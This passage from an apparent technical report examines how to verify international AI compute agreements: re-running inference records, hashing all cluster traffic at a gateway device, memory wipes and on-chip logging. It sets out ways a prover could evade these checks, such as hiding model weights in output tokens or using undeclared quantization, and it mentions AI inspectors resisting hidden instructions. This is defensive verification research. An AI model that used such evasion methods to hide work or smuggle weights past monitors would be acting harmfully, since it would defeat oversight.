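| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored results for earlier tokens cut to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The row for 4-bit weights matters most for compute accounting, because a prover who secretly used them could serve the model with less computing and use the rest for something else. The method detects this within a few hundred tokens. It misses the change of temperature, but that change frees no computing. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change too.

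A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. While the model runs, the prover records a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint from its own pass. Four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in the same model. However, this method does not show that the declared model wrote the text, because a prover could write an answer with a small model and then run it through the declared one to get valid fingerprints.

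Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save nothing, since the declared model still has to process every token. That is true if the verifier counts operations, but if it counts chip-hours, the prover saves time, because processing a finished text takes a third to a fifth of the time needed to write one. An agreement that balances chip-hours should therefore require the seed-based test too.

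Even then, an answer that looks genuine does not show how long the chips took to produce it. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, which often makes inference two to three times as fast. Some versions produce the same tokens as ordinary inference, so a prover could secretly use one and inflate its declaration by claiming the time ordinary inference would have taken. Karvonen and colleagues outline a method for verifying speculative decoding when the prover declares it, but they have not tested the method.

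### From company security to treaty verification

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used the seed-based method to detect an intruder who smuggles a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in the model's answers. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For each token, they estimated how likely rounding differences alone were to have led to that choice.

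This estimate was sometimes wrong. In the experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the program added noise. They classified a token that failed the first test as suspicious if it ranked near the top and as dangerous if it ranked low.

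For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the combined test limited an intruder to hiding less than 0.5% of the information it could otherwise send. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but the list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters to a verifier who runs thousands of checks.

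The design assumes that the company keeps a complete, tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, which the intruder cannot alter. Under a treaty, the prover is the suspect and also runs the servers that would write the log. The verifier would need an independent record to check the log against, such as hashes from network taps. It would also have to prevent the prover from choosing the seeds, because a prover who can try many seeds can select the outputs it wants.

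Both methods also need the model's weights. A company checking its own service has them, but a foreign verifier could use them only inside a trusted cluster.

### Can a large fleet be repeatable?

Large operators might object that they cannot make results exactly repeatable across a whole fleet. Deterministic kernels guarantee identical results only on a fixed set-up, but these operators run several generations of chips, change their software often and tune it for speed.

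The 2025 results suggest that inference can be checked without repeating it exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights even when the honest runs used a mix of A100 and H200 chips. Some evidence also comes from a commercial service, OpenAI's public interface. Rinberg and colleagues sent it thousands of requests with fixed seeds, and the answers differed at only a few token positions.

Mixing hardware makes the checks less sensitive. To detect the 8-bit change in Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.28 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used A100s. Software can matter even more. Honest runs of a widely used inference program from Hugging Face produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit change, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded the program from their main comparison for that model. A verifier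 that accepted such differences as normal would also have to accept some shortcuts.

The declaration also has to specify more than the model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two came close to what they advertised, and the other three differed more. At least two of those three used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explained much of the difference. Under an agreement, an undeclared template could look like a substituted model.

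A reasonable rule would require the trusted cluster to be able to reproduce the prover's work, whether or not the fleet can repeat it exactly. The cluster would need a server of each type in use and a copy of every software version, and the prover would have to note in each record which ones it used. A verifier with a few large provers could manage this.

There is less evidence for the largest models. The inference tests only covered models with up to 30 billion weights and four chips per model, and the order of additions can vary in more ways when a model is spread over many more chips. Training is even harder to reproduce, because a cluster of 1,000 chips has to reproduce sums that were originally split across tens of thousands of chips. In 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still left the replay of recorded work out of scope and noted that precise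 replay has unsolved challenges.

### How many checks are enough

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives an example in which 3,200 checks would detect misreporting about 96% of the time if 0.1% of records were misreported. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that 460 checks give a 99% chance of detection if 1% of records are misreported. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a company that serves ten times as many users needs no more checks to detect the same rate of misreporting.

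But an agreement would limit an absolute amount of computing, which is a smaller fraction of a larger fleet's work and so takes more checks to find. The example cluster did 9.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month. If false records concealed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 27% of the work, 15 checks would have a 99% chance of finding a false record. For a cluster ten times the size over three months, the same amount would be 0.9% of the work, and the verifier would need about 500 checks. The verifier should also select records in proportion to the computing they claim. Otherwise, a prover could put all the false work into a few very large records that the verifier would rarely choose.

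Thousands of inference checks take almost no compute. Passing 3,200 answers of 500 tokens each through a model with 500 billion weights takes about one chip-hour at 40% of peak speed, not counting the prompts, compared with 55,600 chip-hours for a single training segment in the earlier example.

The harder problem is that the formula assumes a perfect check. If re-running a false record exposed it only half the time, 3,200 checks would find 0.1% misreporting 80% of the time instead of 96%. False alarms are a bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 3,200 honest records would produce about 32 alarms, while a prover misreporting 0.1% of its records would add only about three real ones. At 0.01%, roughly one round in three would produce a false alarm. The verifier would need a more sensitive second test for flagged records, perhaps using the internal fingerprints.

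Averaging over more tokens lowers the false-alarm rate, but it can hide occasional cheating. A batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 20 answers of 500 tokens each. If only one came from a model that uses less compute, averaging it with the other 19 would make the difference harder to detect. Token-DiFR therefore works best against a prover who cheats consistently. To catch one who cheats on a few records, the verifier has to judge each answer separately.

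### Deterrence by random checks

Rinberg and colleagues argue that a defender does not need to catch every violation, because even a small chance of discovery can deter someone who would lose a great deal if caught. They compare random checks to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates could not tell when a guard was watching them. Random checks work this way only if the cheater cannot predict them and cannot complete the violation in a single step.

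Let G be what the prover gains if it succeeds, L what it loses if caught, and P the chance of being caught at any time during the violation. A prover that weighs only the expected result will hold back when

$$P > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Small chances can also add up. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, a secret 90-day training run has about a 60% chance of being caught.

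The argument applies better to a company that wants to keep its customers and licence than to a state that expects a decisive advantage from a forbidden model. If the gain from cheating is ten times the loss from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 91% to deter it. For a state, the loss is also uncertain, because other states have to agree on a penalty and carry it out. North Korea continued to resist full inspections after its referral to the Security Council in 1993.

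Repeating a test every day does not always raise the overall chance of detection, because a forgery that passes once may pass every time. In the simulated power measurements, for example, some of the disguised runs would have stayed hidden however long the meter ran. A state that intends to leave the agreement once its model is ready also only has to avoid detection until then.

Varying the tests would help. It would also help to store programs, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that the verifier can examine them again when methods improve. A prover who is confident of fooling today's tests cannot be sure of fooling the tests used in two years. This would deter only a prover who expects to still be bound by the agreement then.

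### What the prover has to keep

The verifier can use a hash only if the prover can still produce the matching file. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* requires the prover to store all the hashed data for as long as the agreement demands, or for as long as the prover wants to be able to show compliance.

For inference, the prover needs to keep each prompt and answer, the seed, the sampling settings, and the versions of the model, chip and software. For training, it needs to keep the code, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints that include the optimizer state.

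Baker and colleagues expect storage costs and any resulting delay to be small, and a rough calculation for the example cluster supports this for storage costs. Its inference would involve about 12 trillion tokens a month. At four bytes per token, the text would need 48 terabytes. Services that send answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of formatting to each token, so storing all the traffic could take up to 2.4 petabytes. If each checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, 1,000 of them add 6 petabytes. With drives at $20 per terabyte and chips at $30,000 each, storing a month of records would cost about $170,000, or less than 0.01% of the price of 100,000 chips. Ten times as many checkpoints would raise this to about 0.04%.

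Privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost. Some AI companies promise business customers that they will not retain prompts or answers. A trusted cluster can keep inspectors from reading the text, but the company would still break that promise by keeping a large archive, which hackers could steal or a court could demand.

The verifier could choose its sample within a few days and let the prover delete the rest. Customers would then have to accept their records being kept for those few days, but a verifier who became suspicious months later could not go back for more. Alternatively, the agreement could exempt some customers and limit how much computing the exemption covers. If a tenth of the example cluster's inference were exempt, the prover could use those 1.1 million chip-hours a month for 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of secret training. It would reach 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about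 16 months, or in less than two if all inference were exempt.

An agreement would also have to say what happens when the verifier selects a record that the prover has deleted at a customer's request. If the verifier picked another record, the prover could delete every false record that came up. If the verifier counted the deleted work as unaccounted compute, an honest prover could still delete a few records, as long as its total unaccounted compute stayed below the limit.

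## Recording all traffic in and out of a cluster

Re-running a sample of records can expose false records, but not jobs that the prover never recorded. If the prover's own servers produce the hashes, the prover decides what to hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Naci Cankaya and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a device at the edge of the cluster that would hash all traffic in and out of the cluster. Cankaya described a wider system around this device in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper for MIRI.

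The wider system has to work between rival states. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to break the rules, and that the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal the prover's secrets.

### One request, from arrival to audit

The gateway device sits on the cables between the data centre's entrance and its AI chips. Guards, sensors and inspectors would have to ensure that the chips have no other connection to the outside. A customer's question to a model running on those chips would then have to pass through the device.

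1. The question arrives encrypted. A server at the entrance decrypts it and passes it to the gateway device in packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
2. The device cleans the packets. Each has a header with technical details such as connection numbers, and a sender could hide a message in the details it is free to choose. The device overwrites these and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either.
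3. The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups of a fixed size. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the prover gets a copy. Both sides note when each hash arrived.
4. The chips write an answer, which leaves through the same device. The device cleans and hashes it in the same way.
5. The prover stores the question and answer in plain text, along with the settings needed to re-run the job and an index linking hashes to requests.

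The device doesn't separate this question from the file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' requests in the same data stream. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model writes one answer of 120 tokens and another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The prover needs its index to know that it must produce both answers.

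Hashing packets in larger groups means fewer hashes to store but more work to repeat for each check. If the groups were very small, the verifier could guess their contents. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token and read the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as those used for bitcoin mining could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest at least ten tokens per hash, and hashing 100 packets together would remove the problem.

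Months later, the verifier picks one of these hashes at random and sends it as a challenge over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation facility inside the prover's data centre. This facility is Cankaya's version of the trusted cluster. It contains at least three small sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. The prover supplies the stored files. Each set of computers checks that the files match the hash, re-runs the job and tests the result against the agreement's rules. An answer leaves the facility only if all the sets agree on it. If they find no violation, the answer might contain only the hashes they checked.

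Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which the verifier may not trust even in its own computers. The verifier can use a small, simple computer that it does trust to give such a chip the customer's question but withhold the answer the prover recorded. A compromised chip then has to do the calculation because it can't copy the answer.

If the prover cannot produce a file that matches the hash, it fails the audit outright. If the file matches but the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the sets of computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility and the disagreement also needs investigating. The verifier could learn one bit of secret information by deliberately causing such a fault, so the two sides would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

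### How each side checks the other's devices

The gateway device handles the prover's secrets and produces the verifier's evidence, so neither side would let the other build it alone. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried to build such electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In both designs, each side therefore supplies its own processors and watches the other's.

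Optical splitters copy the traffic so that it can be recorded. The simplest kind consists of glass fibres fused together, so that light entering through one fibre leaves through two. A splitter has no electronics that anyone could program to cheat. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The verifier supplies the processor that calculates hashes of the traffic. Because this processor receives the prover's data in plain text, the prover has to be sure that it outputs only hashes. A splitter on the output gives the prover a copy, which the prover checks against hashes it recalculates from its own record of the traffic.

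The verifier's processor could still hide information in the timing of its signals or in properties of the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through a device belonging to the prover, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then retransmits it with its own timing. The prover could use this device to alter the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the final signal back to the verifier's processor, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

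Cleaning the packet headers raises a similar problem. The device cannot fill the free fields with fixed values, because outsiders could hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. It needs random numbers, but whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them jointly. Each commits to a number by handing over its hash, and then both reveal their numbers. The device combines the prover's number a and the verifier's number b bit by bit:

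$$r = a \oplus b$$

The result, r, has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the prover chose 1011 and the verifier 0110, r is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random, and neither can adjust its number after seeing the other's. The two sides prepare long lists of these numbers in advance so that packets do not have to wait. The device must use the numbers in strict order, and both sides can check this through their splitters.

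Each side still needs some processors that it can trust, and both need inspectors to confirm that the cables and splitters are where they should be.

### What the record proves

The gateway device does not detect the prover training a forbidden model on the monitored chips. If the prover then moves the model out, the device hashes it like any other traffic. The prover would have to explain those hashes with a declared job that produces the same data when the verifier re-runs it. Using the forbidden model to answer questions would leave similar evidence, because its answers would not match the declared model's.

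The record therefore covers only part of the completeness check (2A). Undeclared work may still happen, but its results cannot leave the cluster in large amounts without creating hashes that the prover cannot explain.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful checks would also show that the cluster had no time left for hidden work. That follows only if the verifier knows how much of the cluster's capacity the declared work used, so the verifier still needs the balance of chip-hours. The researchers recommend combining the device with other checks on how busy the chips were, and possibly with taps on the network inside the cluster. Internal taps could capture the numbers that chips exchange during training, but the researchers expect them to record only random samples because that traffic is so heavy.

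The design works best for inference, where the monitored unit can be as small as a few hundred chips, whose heavy internal traffic never crosses the boundary. For a declared training run, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. In both cases, the verifier needs an explanation for outgoing traffic unrelated to customers, such as maintenance sessions. Cankaya asks engineers how far it is feasible to require that all outgoing traffic be explainable from incoming traffic. Exempting more traffic from this requirement would let a prover hide more in it.

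### How much could still leak

A prover could hide information in the answers themselves, within the rounding differences that the verifier tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues apply the 0.5% limit from the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues to a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, which leaves a leak of about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

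$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bits per second} = 40\ \text{Mbit/s}$$

At that rate, a 1 TB model could leave the cluster in 2.3 days. Rinberg and colleagues calculated 200 days, but they assumed 1 TB of traffic a day, and by the same measure the 200,000 chips could send about 73 TB a day.

In the worst case, every chip does inference at full capacity and the prover controls every answer. The example cluster from the discussion of chip-hours would then produce about 12 trillion tokens a month, which could carry 150 GB of hidden data. Sending out a 1 TB model this way would take almost seven months.

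The table compares this leak with two others. The first two rates are estimates from Cankaya and colleagues. The third is a possible target for physical leaks, since Cankaya thinks holding them below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

| Possible leak | Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Interruptions blamed on faulty hardware | About 1 kbit a day | Millions of years |
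| Radio, power lines and other physical paths | 1 kbit/s | About 250 years |

The timing and order of packets could also carry a lot of information if nobody controlled them. Fixing both would leave only the opening and closing of connections as a way to signal.

Deterministic inference would greatly reduce the largest leak, because any altered answer would fail the check if the verifier re-ran it. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek published deterministic kernels for a large commercial model in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed.

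The amount of data that could still leak would depend on how many answers the verifier re-ran. Over a year, the 200,000 chips could write about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> tokens. Even if each falsified token carried the full 17 bits, the prover would have to falsify about 0.004% of all tokens to send 1 TB. If each check worked perfectly, about 80,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer.

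Very small leaks matter if the secret result is small. A thousand bits a day would be too little to carry a model but enough to reveal which of several forbidden experiments had worked. Cankaya and colleagues regard hidden work combined with such small leaks as the main remaining risk, and one that the gateway device cannot address. They also place no limit on hidden messages entering the cluster, because customers can write anything in their requests.

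The prover needs much stricter limits on leaks from the evaluation facility, because the verifier's own computers handle model weights and customer data there, and leaking even a few bits could matter. But the facility might fill only three server racks, so it would be easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

### Wiping the memory

If the prover cannot move a forbidden model out of the cluster, it could keep the model on a disk there until it withdrew from the agreement, then remove the monitoring equipment and use the model. A long training run also has to save checkpoints, which take about 6 TB each for a model with 500 billion weights.

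A verifier could counter both by requiring the prover to erase the cluster's memory regularly and prove it has done so. If only approved models and software could be loaded afterwards, a secret training run would have to start again after every wipe. Wiping supports the completeness check by limiting how much undeclared work can build up inside the boundary.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports early tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The verifier supplies a starting value, from which the prover's machines calculate enough data to fill their entire memory. It then asks for the contents of random locations and gives the machines just enough time to look them up. If the answers are correct, the memory must be full of this data, leaving no room for anything else.

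This works only if recalculating an answer takes longer than the time allowed:

$$q < \gamma$$

Here q is the number of hashes a cheating machine can calculate before the deadline, and γ is the smallest number it must calculate to reconstruct a missing answer. In the test of ordinary server memory, the processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second. The team assumed a deadline of one millisecond, so q was 40,900. They arranged the data so that γ was 65,536.

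They measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to the GB200, a newer Nvidia system. Wiping the memory of one GB200 compute tray, without its disks, would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks too would raise this to about 24 hours for a system with 15 TB of storage. The longer estimate is based on a test of a single 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB per second. The drive slowed down after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second, so filling it took about 95 minutes. Writing to several drives in parallel might be much faster, but they had yet to test this.

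A 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the chips' time, and a 24-hour wipe every week about 14%. The shorter wipe leaves out the disks, though, and 15 TB of storage has room for two of the 6 TB checkpoints. samdorey raises the possibility of designing data centres with the storage separate from the compute trays, so that the trays could be wiped more quickly.

The prover also has to wipe everything at once, or it could move data from one machine to another ahead of the wipe. Some memory has to keep the operating system and drivers. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GiB, but if every four chips kept 1 GiB, a cluster of 100,000 chips would keep about 27 TB in total. Much of that would hold necessary software, but the verifier would need a way to confirm this. Network switches have memory too, and the team still has to work out how to wipe it.

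### The Oxford scheme

*Verification for International AI Governance* had outlined a similar scheme in July 2025. It describes two ways to commit to what a data centre computes. One uses security features already present in some AI chips, and the other adds network hardware that commits to all traffic. The gateway device builds on the network approach but differs in how the parties would come to trust the equipment.

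| | Oxford network scheme | Cankaya's system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the parties test secret data | A neutral data centre that they build and secure together | A sealed facility inside each monitored data centre |
| Why they trust the equipment | Both sides inspect it, or they manufacture it together | Each side uses its own processors and watches the other's through splitters |
| Time to deploy | Perhaps several months for the network hardware, a few years for the full system | Weeks or months, as a design goal |

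Joint manufacture is more realistic for network hardware than for AI chips. The monitoring devices do not have to be fast by AI standards, so the parties could make them in older factories with less sensitive technology. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on joint manufacture because they know of no inspection method that provides enough assurance against a highly capable state.

A neutral data centre concentrates the problem in one place that both sides can guard, but the prover has to send its secrets there. In Cankaya's system the secrets never leave the prover's building, even in encrypted form, but every additional evaluation facility is another place where they could leak. Cankaya leaves open whether to build a facility in each data centre or to share a smaller number.

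The Oxford report recommends exploring both of its approaches, since an agreement could use them in parallel and a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the other. It also acknowledges many unanswered questions about how hard it would be to install the network hardware on a large scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

### Totals or a record of every job

Cankaya argues that totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of computing spent on inference, are too coarse to verify most of the rules that states might want. The working paper gives four examples of such rules:

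- AI systems must reason in a form that people can read.
- Developers must report each system during and after training.
- Operators may run only approved systems.
- Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns.

A company may do as many operations when it uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose as when it uses it for a permitted one. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every job, down to a single pass of data through a model. In principle, a verifier could test such records against any rule. It could also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate what future software might detect.

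The best reply is that many proposed agreements limit the amount of computing, and for those a total is the right measure. To enforce a ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a verifier does not need to know what customers asked a model. Recording every conversation creates an archive that a simpler agreement could avoid. Negotiators also choose rules partly based on what they can verify, as Cankaya acknowledges, so they might prefer a crude limit that needs less intrusive checks.

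Detailed records do not settle every question about use either. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud takes judgement. Cankaya proposes that AI systems inspect the samples inside the evaluation facility. Researchers have built prototypes, including one that uses chip readings to classify jobs as training or inference. Such inspectors would need to resist instructions hidden in the text they examine and have a low rate of false alarms.

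Cankaya's argument is convincing for rules about how people use AI. It is less convincing for limits on training, because a verifier could combine totals with a much smaller set of records. The verifier would still need some records, because the chip-hour balance depends on the accuracy check. It would also need the totals, because records alone would miss work whose results never left the cluster. Cankaya includes accounting for the chips' capacity as a supporting measure, and asks readers whether demanding a record of every job is "trying too much".

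### What exists and what it would cost

The gateway device exists only as a design, though many of its components have precedents. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and timestamping traffic | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at the German stock exchange | Tests against a hostile state |
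| Cleaning packets | A device that university researchers built from a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that are harder to tamper with |
| Evaluation facility | Simpler systems for checking nuclear warheads, which reveal only a yes or no | A version for AI workloads |
| Memory wipes | Early tests on single machines | Faster disk wipes and tests on whole clusters |
| Blocking physical leaks | Shielded rooms for secret government work | Equipment cheap enough for large data centres |

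Cankaya and colleagues also ran a Python simulation that processed about 39 Mbit/s. A cluster of 100,000 chips writing answers at full capacity would send about 320 Gbit/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that specialised hardware can close the gap, because commercial devices already handle up to 400 Gbit/s.

Storing the plain text would be the prover's most predictable expense. In the worst case considered, 100,000 chips run only inference for a year and every token leaves in its own wrapper. The archive would reach 1,260 petabytes and need about €22.5 million of disks, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Compressing the text or storing only the tokens could reduce this by several orders of magnitude.

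Cankaya wants the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. The worst-case archive would use up most of the lower budget, leaving little for guards, shielding and an evaluation facility.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace that facility, because the verifier's computers would not have to handle the prover's data. Cankaya argues that they might already be fast enough to check a sample of the answers. In one published test, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred of these chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's answers were false. Larger models would need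 more computing per proof, and existing methods do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

A working prototype would still have to withstand deliberate attacks. A state could build a copy of the system and practise attacking it in secret until it found a method that worked reliably. To counter this, Cankaya proposes using several independent layers of defence, all of which an attacker would have to defeat at once, and inviting outside experts to look for weaknesses before anyone installs the equipment.

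## Logging work on the chip itself

AI chips could also keep records of their own work. The gateway device captures only what crosses a cluster's boundary, but the software that controls a chip handles every program and file the chip uses. If that software could be relied on, the verifier would have a record of every job, including jobs whose results never left the cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include on-chip verification.

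### Secure boot and signed records

When a chip starts, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Secure boot stops the chip from starting unless an approved party, usually the manufacturer, has signed this software. The approved software then stays in control while the chip runs, so it could log every job.

The chip also needs a private key, a secret number that the prover can neither read nor replace. The software uses this key to sign each record. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

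A further feature, Confidential Computing, lets several parties combine encrypted data in one program that they have all examined. The prover could supply a model and the verifier a set of test questions, and neither could read the other's data. The chip then signs the result to show which program produced it. This would do much the same job as a trusted cluster but would not need a separate facility.

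Baker and colleagues outline how these features could support the accuracy check:

1. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights and data.
2. The system software compares this declaration with the code and with how data move while the job runs.
3. The software signs a certificate that links the finished model, or its answers, to the code and data behind them.
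4. The verifier tests the logged data, either through Confidential Computing or in a trusted cluster.

The second step is an open research problem. A prover could hide a forbidden model inside a file that looks like ordinary output, so the software cannot simply treat the last file to leave the cluster as the trained model. It has to identify the weights by how the chips use them. A signature shows which software made the record, but that software could still have accepted a false label.

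### How missing records would show

For the completeness check, the verifier must also know that the prover did not delete certificates or run the chips with logging switched off. Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards, which an agreement could combine.

| Safeguard | What would expose the prover |
|---|---|
| A stored count of certificates that can only go up | The count is higher than the number of certificates the prover hands over |
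| A counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved software | The counter has moved since the last inspection |
| A password from the verifier, held in memory that a restart erases | The chip can no longer return the password |
| The chip-hours used, written on each certificate | The certificates add up to fewer hours than the chips worked |
| A licence that the verifier renews after receiving the certificates | The chip slows down when the licence runs out |

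In the chip-hour example, the cluster was active for 66.7 million chip-hours in a month. If the prover submitted certificates for only 60 million, the chips could have performed about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the missing 6.7 million at 40% of peak speed. To find this gap, the verifier needs a figure for active hours that doesn't come from the certificates, so it would still want an electricity meter or at least a reliable count of the chips. The verifier would also have to detect overclocking, which lets a chip do more work in the same number of hours.

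A prover could also connect unmonitored chips to a monitored cluster and run the secret work on them. To prevent this, each chip could exchange data only with chips that present a signed certificate showing that they run the same logging software.

### A guarantee processor beside the AI chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, proposes moving the checks to a separate processor. This guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip, test its work against agreed rules and sign a certificate that reveals only whether the work passed. It would be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen processors with the published design. A server could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, so that if one were compromised,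 the other two would outvote it.

The guarantee processor is only as reliable as the data it receives, so Petrie and Aarne prefer to put it on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip, an arrangement they call an interlock. The interlock would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read them. This encryption would also let the processor determine how the cluster's chips are connected.

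The placement of the interlock is a compromise between how much data it must handle and how directly it can observe the chip's work. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its own memory, 900 GB per second with neighbouring chips and 128 GB per second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would require computation equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity, respectively. They recommend starting with the network card, which handles the smallest flow and which other companies could replace without redesigning the AI chip. But a processor on the network card would have to check what happens inside the server by reading the chip's memory over a connection, and a sophisticated prover might be able to falsify the data it receives.

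A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. If the agreement requires only a truthful record of past work, the enclosure just has to show if somebody has opened it. If the processor must also prevent future violations, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can remove the controls. For example, a break in a mesh of fine wires could trigger capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

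The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and engineers would need a way to make repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Opening enclosures that often would give a prover many chances to disguise tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, but do not know what this would cost per device. A prover would find it harder to tamper with thousands of chips without inspectors noticing.

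### Logs and declared compute graphs

The simplest use of the guarantee processor is to copy the chip's memory at random moments and store hashes of the copies. In a later audit, the prover produces files that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one copy to the next. Skilled engineers might need a long time to check this, and the prover would have to show them its secrets.

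Petrie and Aarne hope to automate the audit with a compute graph, a list of all the calculations and data transfers that led to a result. A prover could declare the whole graph in advance for a job with fixed steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data determine which weights the chip uses, so the prover's software would have to declare each operation as it happened.

The guarantee processor would test these declarations by repeating some of the operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the speed of a Blackwell, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. If it repeated one operation in 192, chosen at random, it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of about 880 false declarations. A chip that made only false declarations would make that many in a minute and a half, at their estimate of ten operations per second. The calculation assumes that the guarantee processor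 can read the chip's real data.

At 1 KB per operation, 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB of log records a second, or about 2.6 petabytes a month. No single guarantee processor could store or analyse that much, so the processors would have to divide up the graph and pass on summaries.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

A much smaller log can summarise the number of operations behind a model. A single running total would count some operations twice, because chips constantly send results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and returns it. If B reported a total of 3,000 and A added that to its own 2,000, the log would show 5,000 operations when the chips had done only 3,000.

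Under the scheme in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each chip's interlock keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The interlock adds the chip's own operations to that count as it works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its whole log first.
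4. The receiving interlock adds any new entries to its own log. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

For chip B receiving data from chip A, the last step is

$$L_B(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_B(s),\, L_A(s)\big)$$

where L<sub>B</sub>(s) is the count that B's log holds for chip s. The compute behind B's output is then the sum of all the entries:

$$F = \sum_s L_B(s)$$

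In the example, A's final log has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so the log for 100,000 chips would be about 3 MB.

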